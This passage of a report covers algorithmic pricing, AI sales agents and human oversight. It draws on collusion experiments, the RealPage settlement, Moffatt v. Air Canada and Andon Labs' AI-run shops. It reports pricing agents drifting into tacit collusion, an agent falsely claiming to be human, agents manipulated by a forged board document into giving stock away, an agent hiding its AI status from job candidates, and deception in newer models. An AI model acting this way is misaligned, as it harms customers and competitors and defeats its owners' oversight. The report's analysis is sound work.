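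Later studies found this result to be fragile. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs do not collude if they try enough random prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) recounts that programs have also failed to sustain high prices against opponents they had not trained with, although its own results suggest that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion. Unfamiliar opponents are probably common in practice. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports that vendors increasingly offer self-learning software to small sellers on sites such as Amazon, and those sellers' rivals may use something different.

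In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in every combination, including each with itself, to make 28 markets. They ran each market ten times for ten million rounds, with all customers buying from the cheaper seller. In 25 of the 28 markets, prices ended close to the competitive level. The clearest exception was the market where both sellers used UCB, a method that favours options that might still turn out well. Their price stayed at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest price allowed).

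Prices took so long to fall that this is less reassuring than it sounds. When neither seller used a method that works out what other prices would have earned, the typical market took about 600,000 rounds to settle, or 68 years for shops that change their prices every hour. When both sellers used such a method, they settled within 10,000 rounds, or about 14 months at the same pace.

There is less evidence from real markets. *Learning to Charge More* reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations and found that pricing software raised margins only where more than one station competed. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since stations with no rivals should also have gained if it were simply better at judging demand.

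### Language models as pricing agents

Language models do not need a long training period in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, examined whether pricing agents built on these models would reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such an outcome "autonomous algorithmic collusion".

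Bichler and colleagues repeated Fish and colleagues' set-up. In every round, each agent saw all past prices, including its rival's, and posted a price. Prices came close to those that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. They were lower when all customers went to the cheaper seller, but still well above the competitive level.

In one run, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without a sale. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price exactly. The two split the customers, so the program kept making sales and raising its price. In round 21, both reached the highest price allowed, and they stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows how matching alone can raise prices.

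Bichler and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a different design. They gave each agent a summary of its own results and let it revise its pricing only every 25 rounds. When two of these agents competed in the market where all customers chose the cheaper seller, prices fell close to cost.

To find out why, they changed one feature of the original design at a time and ran each version five times. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices the most. The results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

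Agents can also profit from undercutting. The agents with summaries earned 71–72% of all profit against four standard learning methods over 2,000 rounds, mostly by charging less than their opponents. An agent that keeps its price high also risks being undercut. One learning method stayed just below such an agent's price and earned 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

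*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. In the bicycle example, a shop that valued a euro earned next month at 50 cents today would undercut its rival, however patient the rival was.

These results make the information an agent sees at least as important to a business as the agent's instructions. A manager may find nothing wrong with a prompt that asks for higher profit, and Bichler and colleagues warn that checking the prompt and the model is not enough. The manager could stop the agent from seeing competitors' prices, but the agent would then lose information it needs to compete.

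The agents' written notes may also matter in a legal dispute. In the design with the full record, 94% of the notes mentioned ideas such as avoiding a price war or holding a high price as an anchor. Bichler and colleagues caution that such notes may not reflect how a model chose its price. Still, a company that stores thousands of them would find it awkward to argue that it did not know what its software was doing.

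### RealPage and automatic acceptance

The Justice Department sued RealPage, the largest provider of rent-setting software for apartment buildings in the US, in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used landlords' confidential data, such as signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department argued that landlords who agreed to use the products had unlawfully agreed to share this data and align their prices.

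One disputed feature was auto-accept, which puts recommended rents into effect without anyone approving them. The Justice Department alleged that Greystar, a large landlord, had given its standard auto-accept settings to Willow Bridge, a competitor that had asked for them. If two competitors use the same settings, their software may automatically accept the same increases.

RealPage replied that its software only suggests rents and that customers accept the suggestions less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. But tenants described pressure to accept them. Their lawsuit said that the software recorded which employees asked to depart from a recommendation and that some property managers' pay depended on following its recommendations, ProPublica reports.

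A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. The terms, set out in the proposed judgment that the Justice Department (2025) filed, include these:

- The software may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions.
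- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Each landlord must choose its own auto-accept limits, including the largest increase or decrease.
- The software's limits on rent changes must allow decreases as large as the increases.
- RealPage may not make it harder to reject a recommendation or reward anyone for accepting one.

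A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for seven, although the department can end it after four.

The settlement still lets a landlord use auto-accept to have software set every rent, provided the landlord chooses the limits, so a person has to decide only the settings. The law firm Fenwick is slightly stricter in *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, advising companies to design features that support their clients' decisions instead of replacing them.

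RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to ProPublica. The settlement still lets RealPage's software use rents that competitors advertise publicly. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement a sham and told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing." His objection fits the experiments with language models, in which agents could keep prices high just by seeing each other's posted prices.

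Other claims have cost more. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in the RealPage rent-pricing case (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A group of states is still pursuing its own claims and argues that the federal settlement did not end them, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

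### Why a manager's approval does not cure coordination

Meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22. Competition law, by contrast, forbids anticompetitive agreements between competitors, however they carry them out. If landlords have agreed to set rents using one another's confidential data, a manager who approves each rent by hand is still carrying out that agreement.

RealPage's acceptance rate is a weak defence because a recommendation can affect the rent even when the manager doesn't accept it. Suppose a manager would have asked for $1,500 a month, sees a recommendation of $1,700 and settles on $1,600. RealPage could count this as a rejection, but the tenant still pays $100 a month more than they otherwise would have.

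The manager may not be able to tell whether the software based a recommended rent of $1,700 on the landlord's own empty apartments or on a competitor's leases. Someone therefore has to check the data sources and settings before the landlord starts using the software. The Justice Department took this approach in a settlement with Willow Bridge that it proposed in July 2026. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would require Willow Bridge to get a certificate of compliance from the vendor of any outside pricing software other than RealPage's. It would also bar Willow Bridge from using outside software that requires or rewards accepting recommended rents.

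A price can be lawful even if no person approved it. For example, a bicycle shop can generally let software set its prices based on its own stock and the prices in a competitor's window, without anyone checking the results. The National Law Review notes that Greystar's settlement also allows algorithmic pricing under certain conditions.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses coordination through pricing methods that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. A business may not use or supply such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another business into adopting the method's recommended prices. The law protects a business's freedom to reject those prices but does not require a person to approve them. It applies even when the data isn't confidential, which partly answers Hepner's objection.

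### Disclosure duties and bans on personal prices

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers before they buy if the price was personalised using automated decision-making. Sellers do not have to say which data they used or how much other people pay, and the duty does not cover dynamic pricing that uses no personal data.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which the state has applied since November 2025, requires businesses to display a clear notice with the price saying that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Customers would still have to compare the price with someone else's to learn whether it is a good one.

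In 2026 several US states and cities went further and banned surveillance pricing. New Jersey's governor signed a ban and a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels in July, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). Smalley reports that Connecticut and Maryland also have bans and that Seattle adopted one in October. New York City's council passed a ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. The mayor welcomed it but had not yet signed it when the privacy group EPIC published *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. A similar New York State bill, passed in June, still needed the governor's signature in mid-November.

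| Rule | Practice | What it mainly demands | Must a person decide each price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Personalised pricing | Disclosure | No |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Personalised pricing | Disclosure | No |
| State and city bans | Personalised pricing | An end to the practice | No |
| California's AB 325 | Coordination | No collusion or coercion through shared pricing methods | No |
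| RealPage settlement | Coordination | Limits on data and software features | No, but each landlord must set its own auto-accept limits |

Lawmakers have acted before anyone knows how common personalized prices are. Smalley notes that public evidence is limited, although many people suspect grocery shops, airlines and ride-hailing companies of personalizing prices. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The answers should show how common the practice is, at least among large companies.

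Discounts will probably be the hardest part of pricing to regulate under the bans. New York City's ban exempts genuine and transparent discounts, such as loyalty schemes and reductions for students. But a shop could raise a bicycle's list price from €2,400 to €2,520 and let software send most customers a personal coupon for €120. Most customers would still pay €2,400, while those without a coupon would pay €2,520. The discount would not be genuine even if a manager approved each coupon.

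## AI sales agents and the promises they make

The bicycle shop can look up every price its software has set, but its AI sales agent writes a new reply to each customer, and nobody at the shop reads it before it is sent. This lack of review rarely releases the shop from responsibility for the reply. What the shop owes depends on whether the reply was a false statement, an offer the customer accepted, or a mistake she should have noticed.

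### Three replies about one bicycle

Suppose a shop sells a bicycle for €2,400 and accepts returns for 14 days. A customer asks in the chat window whether she can return it after a month, and the AI sales agent wrongly says yes. She buys the bicycle because of this misleading statement, the shop refuses to take it back on day 25, and she resells it for €1,900. Relying on the agent has cost her €500, which she can usually claim if the shop was careless. In many legal systems, she could also argue that the longer return period became part of the sale.

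If the agent instead writes "€2,100 if you order today" and the customer orders the bicycle, she and the shop have probably made a contract. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other side only has to accept it, and this one has a product, a price and a deadline. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The shop must deliver the bicycle for €2,100 or pay her the extra €300 it would cost to buy one elsewhere.

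Now suppose the agent drops two zeros and offers the bicycle for €24, and she orders ten. A buyer who knows that a price is a mistake generally can't hold the seller to it. Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this rule in 2005 in Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall, which Legal Wires has summarised. Six buyers had ordered 1,606 laser printers at S$66 each from a website that should have listed them at S$3,854, and the court released the seller from the orders.

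A price of €1,200 would be much harder to judge, because shops do sometimes sell last year's model at half price.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within days, but the airline refused the reduction.

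The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the statement was untrue or misleading, the airline made it negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada's main argument against reasonable reliance was that the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other.

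Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase that news reports often attribute to the airline. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because employees are separate legal persons and their company is still usually liable for what they tell customers in the course of their work.

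The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what it believed Moffatt had paid and what the tickets would have cost at the bereavement fare. Two $10 addition errors made the award $20 too low. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put a person where they would have been without the false statement, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. But the award gave Moffatt roughly the deal that the chatbot had described. For a business, the difference between a misleading statement and a binding offer may therefore matter less than the textbooks suggest.

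The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it doesn't come from a court, and Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff without providing a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted term could have protected it. Such a term could be hard to enforce against consumers in the EU, because the Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists terms that limit a seller's duty to honour "commitments undertaken by his agents" as potentially unfair. Whether "agents" includes software is uncertain.

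Moffatt also spoke to an Air Canada employee, calling on the day of the first booking to ask about the size of the discount. The employee quoted about $380 for each flight. There was no evidence that either of them mentioned applying for the discount afterwards. The call did not serve as a review of what the chatbot had written.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

US law has long allowed software to form contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something she knows will make the agent complete the deal, such as pressing "buy". The act leaves the terms of the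 contract to ordinary law.

The United Nations' trade law commission has written a more detailed set of rules for AI. UNCITRAL (2025) published its Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but it is a useful statement of where the law is heading. Four of its articles bear on sales agents:

- Article 5 upholds a contract even if no person reviewed any step in making it.
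- Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another method.
- Article 8, which is optional, stops a party from relying on some unexpected actions.
- Article 10 stops a business from escaping a legal duty solely because it used an automated system.

If a vendor runs the chat agent on its own computers, Article 7 would still normally attribute the agent's offers to the shop. According to the guide, judges should consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The shop may have a claim against the vendor, but the model law does not govern that claim. The drafters chose "action" over "decision" to avoid implying that software has a will of its own.

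Article 8 applies only if the shop could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the customer knew or should have known that the shop didn't expect it. The €24 bicycle sale probably meets both conditions. The €2,100 sale fails the second, because a 12.5% discount looks normal to a customer. If a customer spends an hour talking the agent down to €300, she knows the shop wouldn't want the deal, but the shop may fail the first condition, since anyone who has read about AI agents knows that people can talk them into bad deals. The shop would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or fraud, which Article 8 leaves in place.

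Businesses that trade with each other can settle such questions in advance, but someone buying one bicycle has no chance to negotiate terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft.

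### Quoine v. B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

The rule on mistaken prices depends on what the buyer knew. It is easy enough to apply to a person who sees a bicycle offered for €24, but a program that accepts the offer doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense.

Singapore's highest court considered this problem in a dispute between Quoine, which operated a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a firm that used a program to trade on it. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the data. Quoine's software then made two customers buy ether from B2C2 at about the fallback price, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

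Quoine argued that the trades rested on the customers' mistaken belief that the platform had safeguards against trades at such prices. The trial court accepted that they honestly held this belief, as Kingsley Napley recounts, so the case depended on whether B2C2 knew of it. In 2020, four of the five appeal judges upheld the ruling that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

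The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's program was deterministic: it always produced the same output from the same input, and it could act only within parameters that a person had set. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. This was not true of B2C2's programmer.

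The trial judge had considered only the programmer's state of mind while writing the software. The appeal court also considered his state of mind from then until the contract was formed. This closes a loophole, because a firm could otherwise write a program innocently, later discover that it was profiting from other people's errors, and leave it running.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that a price 250 times the market rate was a mistake.

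Mance's approach looks better suited to language models. The Quoine programmer had typed in the number 10, but nobody types in the offers that a language model makes. Suppose the woman's own shopping agent deals with the shop's agent, and they agree on €24 while she is asleep. Her agent's developer has never heard of the shop, and she learns the price when she wakes up. Under the majority's test, it is hard to find anyone who knew of the mistake before the contract was made. Under Mance's, she can't keep the bicycle, because she would have seen the error immediately if she had been watching. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the question to judges.

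### Experiments with AI-run shops

A business is usually legally responsible for bad bargains made by its AI agent. The best public evidence of how often agents make such bargains comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses.

#### Project Vend

In the first half of 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products, with the condition that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on Slack. It lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing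 a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, neither of which had been trained to run a shop. Claudius also got a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering goods, and a stock list showing what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

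One of the changes that helped most was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them. Prices rose and deliveries took longer, but the quotes became realistic. This procedure directly addresses the kind of error in Moffatt, because the agent has to check the facts before it makes a promise.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and helped less. Financial decisions needed its approval, and discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour shared the weaknesses of the agent it supervised.

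Customers still found ways to take advantage of the agents. An engineer got both of them to agree to a fixed-price contract for onions in January, which they dropped only when a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a man called Mihir had won the job, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

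Wall Street Journal reporters, who had their own machine, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. Among other methods, they used a forged document saying the company's board had suspended Seymour's power to approve anything.

#### Shops and cafés in 2026

These failures all date from 2025, and Anthropic has released more capable models since. According to Fortune (2026), the vending machine had become too small a challenge, so Andon Labs now has agents running whole shops and cafés.

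Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, opened in April 2026. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, started with $100,000 and handles hiring, stock, prices, customers and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The shop has no price tags. Customers pick up a telephone receiver and Luna quotes a price, such as $28 for a mug or $14 for a handful of pistachios, according to the trade group Shop! Association. Luna has also made agreements with outsiders, including consignment deals with local artists, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name.

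By mid-September the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) takes these details from a reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. Luna's main problem is judging what people want to buy. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that it could do each task but might lack "something more strategic". This weakness differs from Claudius's, because a shop can lose money on unpopular stock without making promises it can't keep.

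Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations at a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong business after two weeks. Two weeks of sales, many of them probably to curious visitors, are weak evidence of lasting profit.

How far these businesses run without people is also disputed. Andon Labs describes them as having no human decision-makers, but the reporter in San Francisco wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Felix Carson, a shop assistant, told IEEE Spectrum magazine that it was "almost like I'm running the store". In its second phase, Claudius could not pay suppliers, a restriction meant to ensure that it always checked with a person before buying anything. The improved results therefore come from better models working within limits that people had set,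 and these trials do not show how the same models would have done without those limits.

In September, Andon Labs began offering other companies its platform, Pion, through a waiting list. Pion gives AI agents access to email, phones and bank accounts.

### Persuasive agents

Claudius's typical fault was to be too generous to customers. An agent can also be too good at selling to them.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant to a shop because people gave their own money. The same ratio may not hold for sales, though, because a buyer compares prices and gets something in return.

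When a sales agent becomes more persuasive, more customers buy after reading its false statements, even if it makes no more errors. Suppose the shop's agent has 10,000 conversations a month and misstates the return policy in 1% of them, so that 100 customers get the wrong answer. If 5% of customers buy a bicycle, five of those 100 will have bought one after being misinformed. If a more persuasive agent gets 15% to buy, the number rises to 15. Even if the shop also halved the error rate, it would expect seven or eight such customers instead of five.

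A persuasive AI sales agent may also strengthen the customer's legal claim. Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on the chatbot. A customer will find that easier to show after an agent has spent twenty minutes fluently answering every doubt than after reading a single line on a web page.

### The EU's rules on disclosure and manipulation

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider is usually the vendor, but a shop that has an agent built for it and runs it under its own name is normally a provider too.

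Putting the AI notice in the chat window is safer than leaving disclosure to the agent. When the AI agent Luna was hiring for Andon Market, it did not tell candidates it was an AI if it thought that would make hiring them less likely, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. An agent with a sales target could do the same with customers.

Disclosure lets the woman know she is talking to an AI, but not whether its answer about returns is right or whether it is allowed to offer her a discount. It also doesn't reduce the shop's liability. Moffatt knew, or could easily have guessed, that the replies came from a chatbot, and the tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on them.

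Article 5 of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Both bans apply even if nobody intended the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

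The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, so it leaves out a good deal of bad selling. If a shop's AI agent falsely claims that only two bicycles are left, the customer still ends up with a bicycle she more or less wanted. EU consumer law already forbids that lie. An agent that detects from a man's messages that he is behind on his rent, and then presses him to take a loan, is much closer to the AI Act's ban. Honest persuasion remains lawful however well it works, and according to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't manipulation in itself.

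### Will better agents make oversight unnecessary?

According to *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the site of its investor, Y Combinator, "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The claim has some merit. A person who approves whatever Luna proposes adds little, and nobody could read every reply in a busy chat window in time. More competent models have also stopped making some kinds of mistakes. A model that accounts for the 1958 law won't agree to the onion contract, and one that checks delivery times won't promise goods for Tuesday that arrive on Friday.

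Greater competence doesn't make an agent honest. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* (2026) lists deceptive behaviour in newer Claude models among the problems that Andon Labs has found. A shop owner will notice when a gullible agent loses the shop money, but has less reason to look for deception, which may raise the shop's profits at the customer's expense.

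An AI sales agent can also make unwanted promises without making an error. Suppose it correctly judges that a customer will leave unless she gets 15% off and two years of free servicing. The owner may still reasonably refuse those terms, depending on the shop's cash, its plans for next year and how other customers would react. Shops limit the discounts that even their best salespeople can give for the same reasons.

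The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, separates two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the business has allowed. Apparent authority is what the business has led outsiders to believe it has allowed. Software isn't an agent in this legal sense, but the distinction fits AI sales agents well because customers can't see their instructions. If a shop puts an AI sales agent in its chat window and lets it quote prices, a customer can reasonably take an ordinary discount as genuine, even if the instructions forbid it.

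An agent can't determine the limits of its authority through good reasoning alone, because its owner sets them. The forged board document fooled the agents on the Journal's machine partly because they were credulous and partly because they had no reliable way to check who was entitled to give them orders. A smarter agent would be more suspicious of the document but would still need a reliable way to check it with the actual board.

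A shop can oversee an AI sales agent without having a person read every chat. For example, it can cap discounts at 5% in the software that issues them, so that no customer gets more than that, whatever is said in the chat. But even if the agent makes only one wrong promise in 10,000 conversations, someone at the shop has to decide whether to honour it, and needs a record of the conversation to do so.

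## Whether human reviewers improve automated decisions

Rules that call for human review rest on the assumption that a competent person will catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments. People who get advice from software usually decide better than people who work alone, but often worse than the software alone. The exceptions include several commercial studies in which people improved the results because they had information the software lacked.

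### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, as when a loan officer misses a forged payslip that the system didn't flag. In a commission error, a person follows advice that other evidence contradicts. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

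The same reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice without good reason. Researchers call this algorithm aversion or underreliance. US judges frequently override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and Green cites evidence that this has raised detention rates.

Whether a review helps depends on the balance between the mistakes it removes and the mistakes it adds:

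errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Suppose a lender's software gets 80 of 1,000 applications wrong. A reviewer corrects half of these but also reverses 5% of the 920 right decisions. She leaves 40 mistakes and adds 46, for a total of 86, so the lender would have done slightly better without her. She may still believe she is helping, since she can point to 40 mistakes she caught.

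More accurate software is harder for the reviewer to improve on. If the software got only 20 applications wrong, the same reviewer would correct 10 of those mistakes but add 49 by reversing correct decisions, raising the total from 20 to 59. She would reduce the total only if she reversed less than about 1% of the correct decisions.

Meeting a minimum override rate doesn't prove that a review is real, because reviewers can meet it by reversing correct decisions. If software is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers reverse 5% of its yes-or-no decisions, they change at least 3% of all decisions from right to wrong. Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, because such guidance encourages overrides without improving them.

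### The person, the machine and the two together

To learn whether review helps, a researcher has to measure how well the person and the machine each do alone and how well they do together. Many studies don't test the machine alone, so they can make review look helpful even when the machine would do better without it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People with advice from an AI were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%). When the task was to identify birds, people and the AI together were right 90% of the time, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

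Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They have since done a similar analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the results are), with a correction for small samples. A positive g means that the person and the AI together did better than whatever they were compared with.

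| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Together, against the person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the last figure | 370 | 171 |

If results follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means that a typical result from a person and an AI together would be better than about 36% of the results from whichever of the two performs better alone.

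The comparison is a little harsh, because a business choosing in advance may not know whether its staff or its software will do better. When they are about equally good, chance also inflates the result of whichever came out ahead. The 2026 figures are also weaker because only 30 papers were checked at each stage of the AI agents' work. But two sets of studies with almost no overlap found results in the same direction.

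In the 2024 analysis, the effect of combining people and AI varied widely by task. Performance fell when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). It rose when they created something, such as text or a picture (g = 0.19), though this gain was not clearly different from zero. So a marketer who reworks an AI's draft advertisement may well add more than a reviewer who approves its credit decisions.

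Relative skill mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). The 2026 analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so the models tested are probably older than those businesses now use. As models improve, a reviewer will lower accuracy on more tasks.

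In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. Businesses usually organise review the same way. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, too few to support a conclusion. With more evidence by 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. They warn that the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

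Explanations are a less certain remedy. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In an experiment that researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

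### Reviewers and discrimination

Lawmakers often want a reviewer to prevent discrimination as well as error. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to make twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

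The applicants were real people, 528 of whom had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

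The warning seems to have had little effect, because participants followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI, participants had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The reviewers did not follow either AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always taking its advice. Because reviewers overrode the AI so often, Gaudeul and colleagues call the main problem algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the discriminatory AI still changed whom they chose, so reviewers can reject much of a system's advice and still pick up its bias from the rest.

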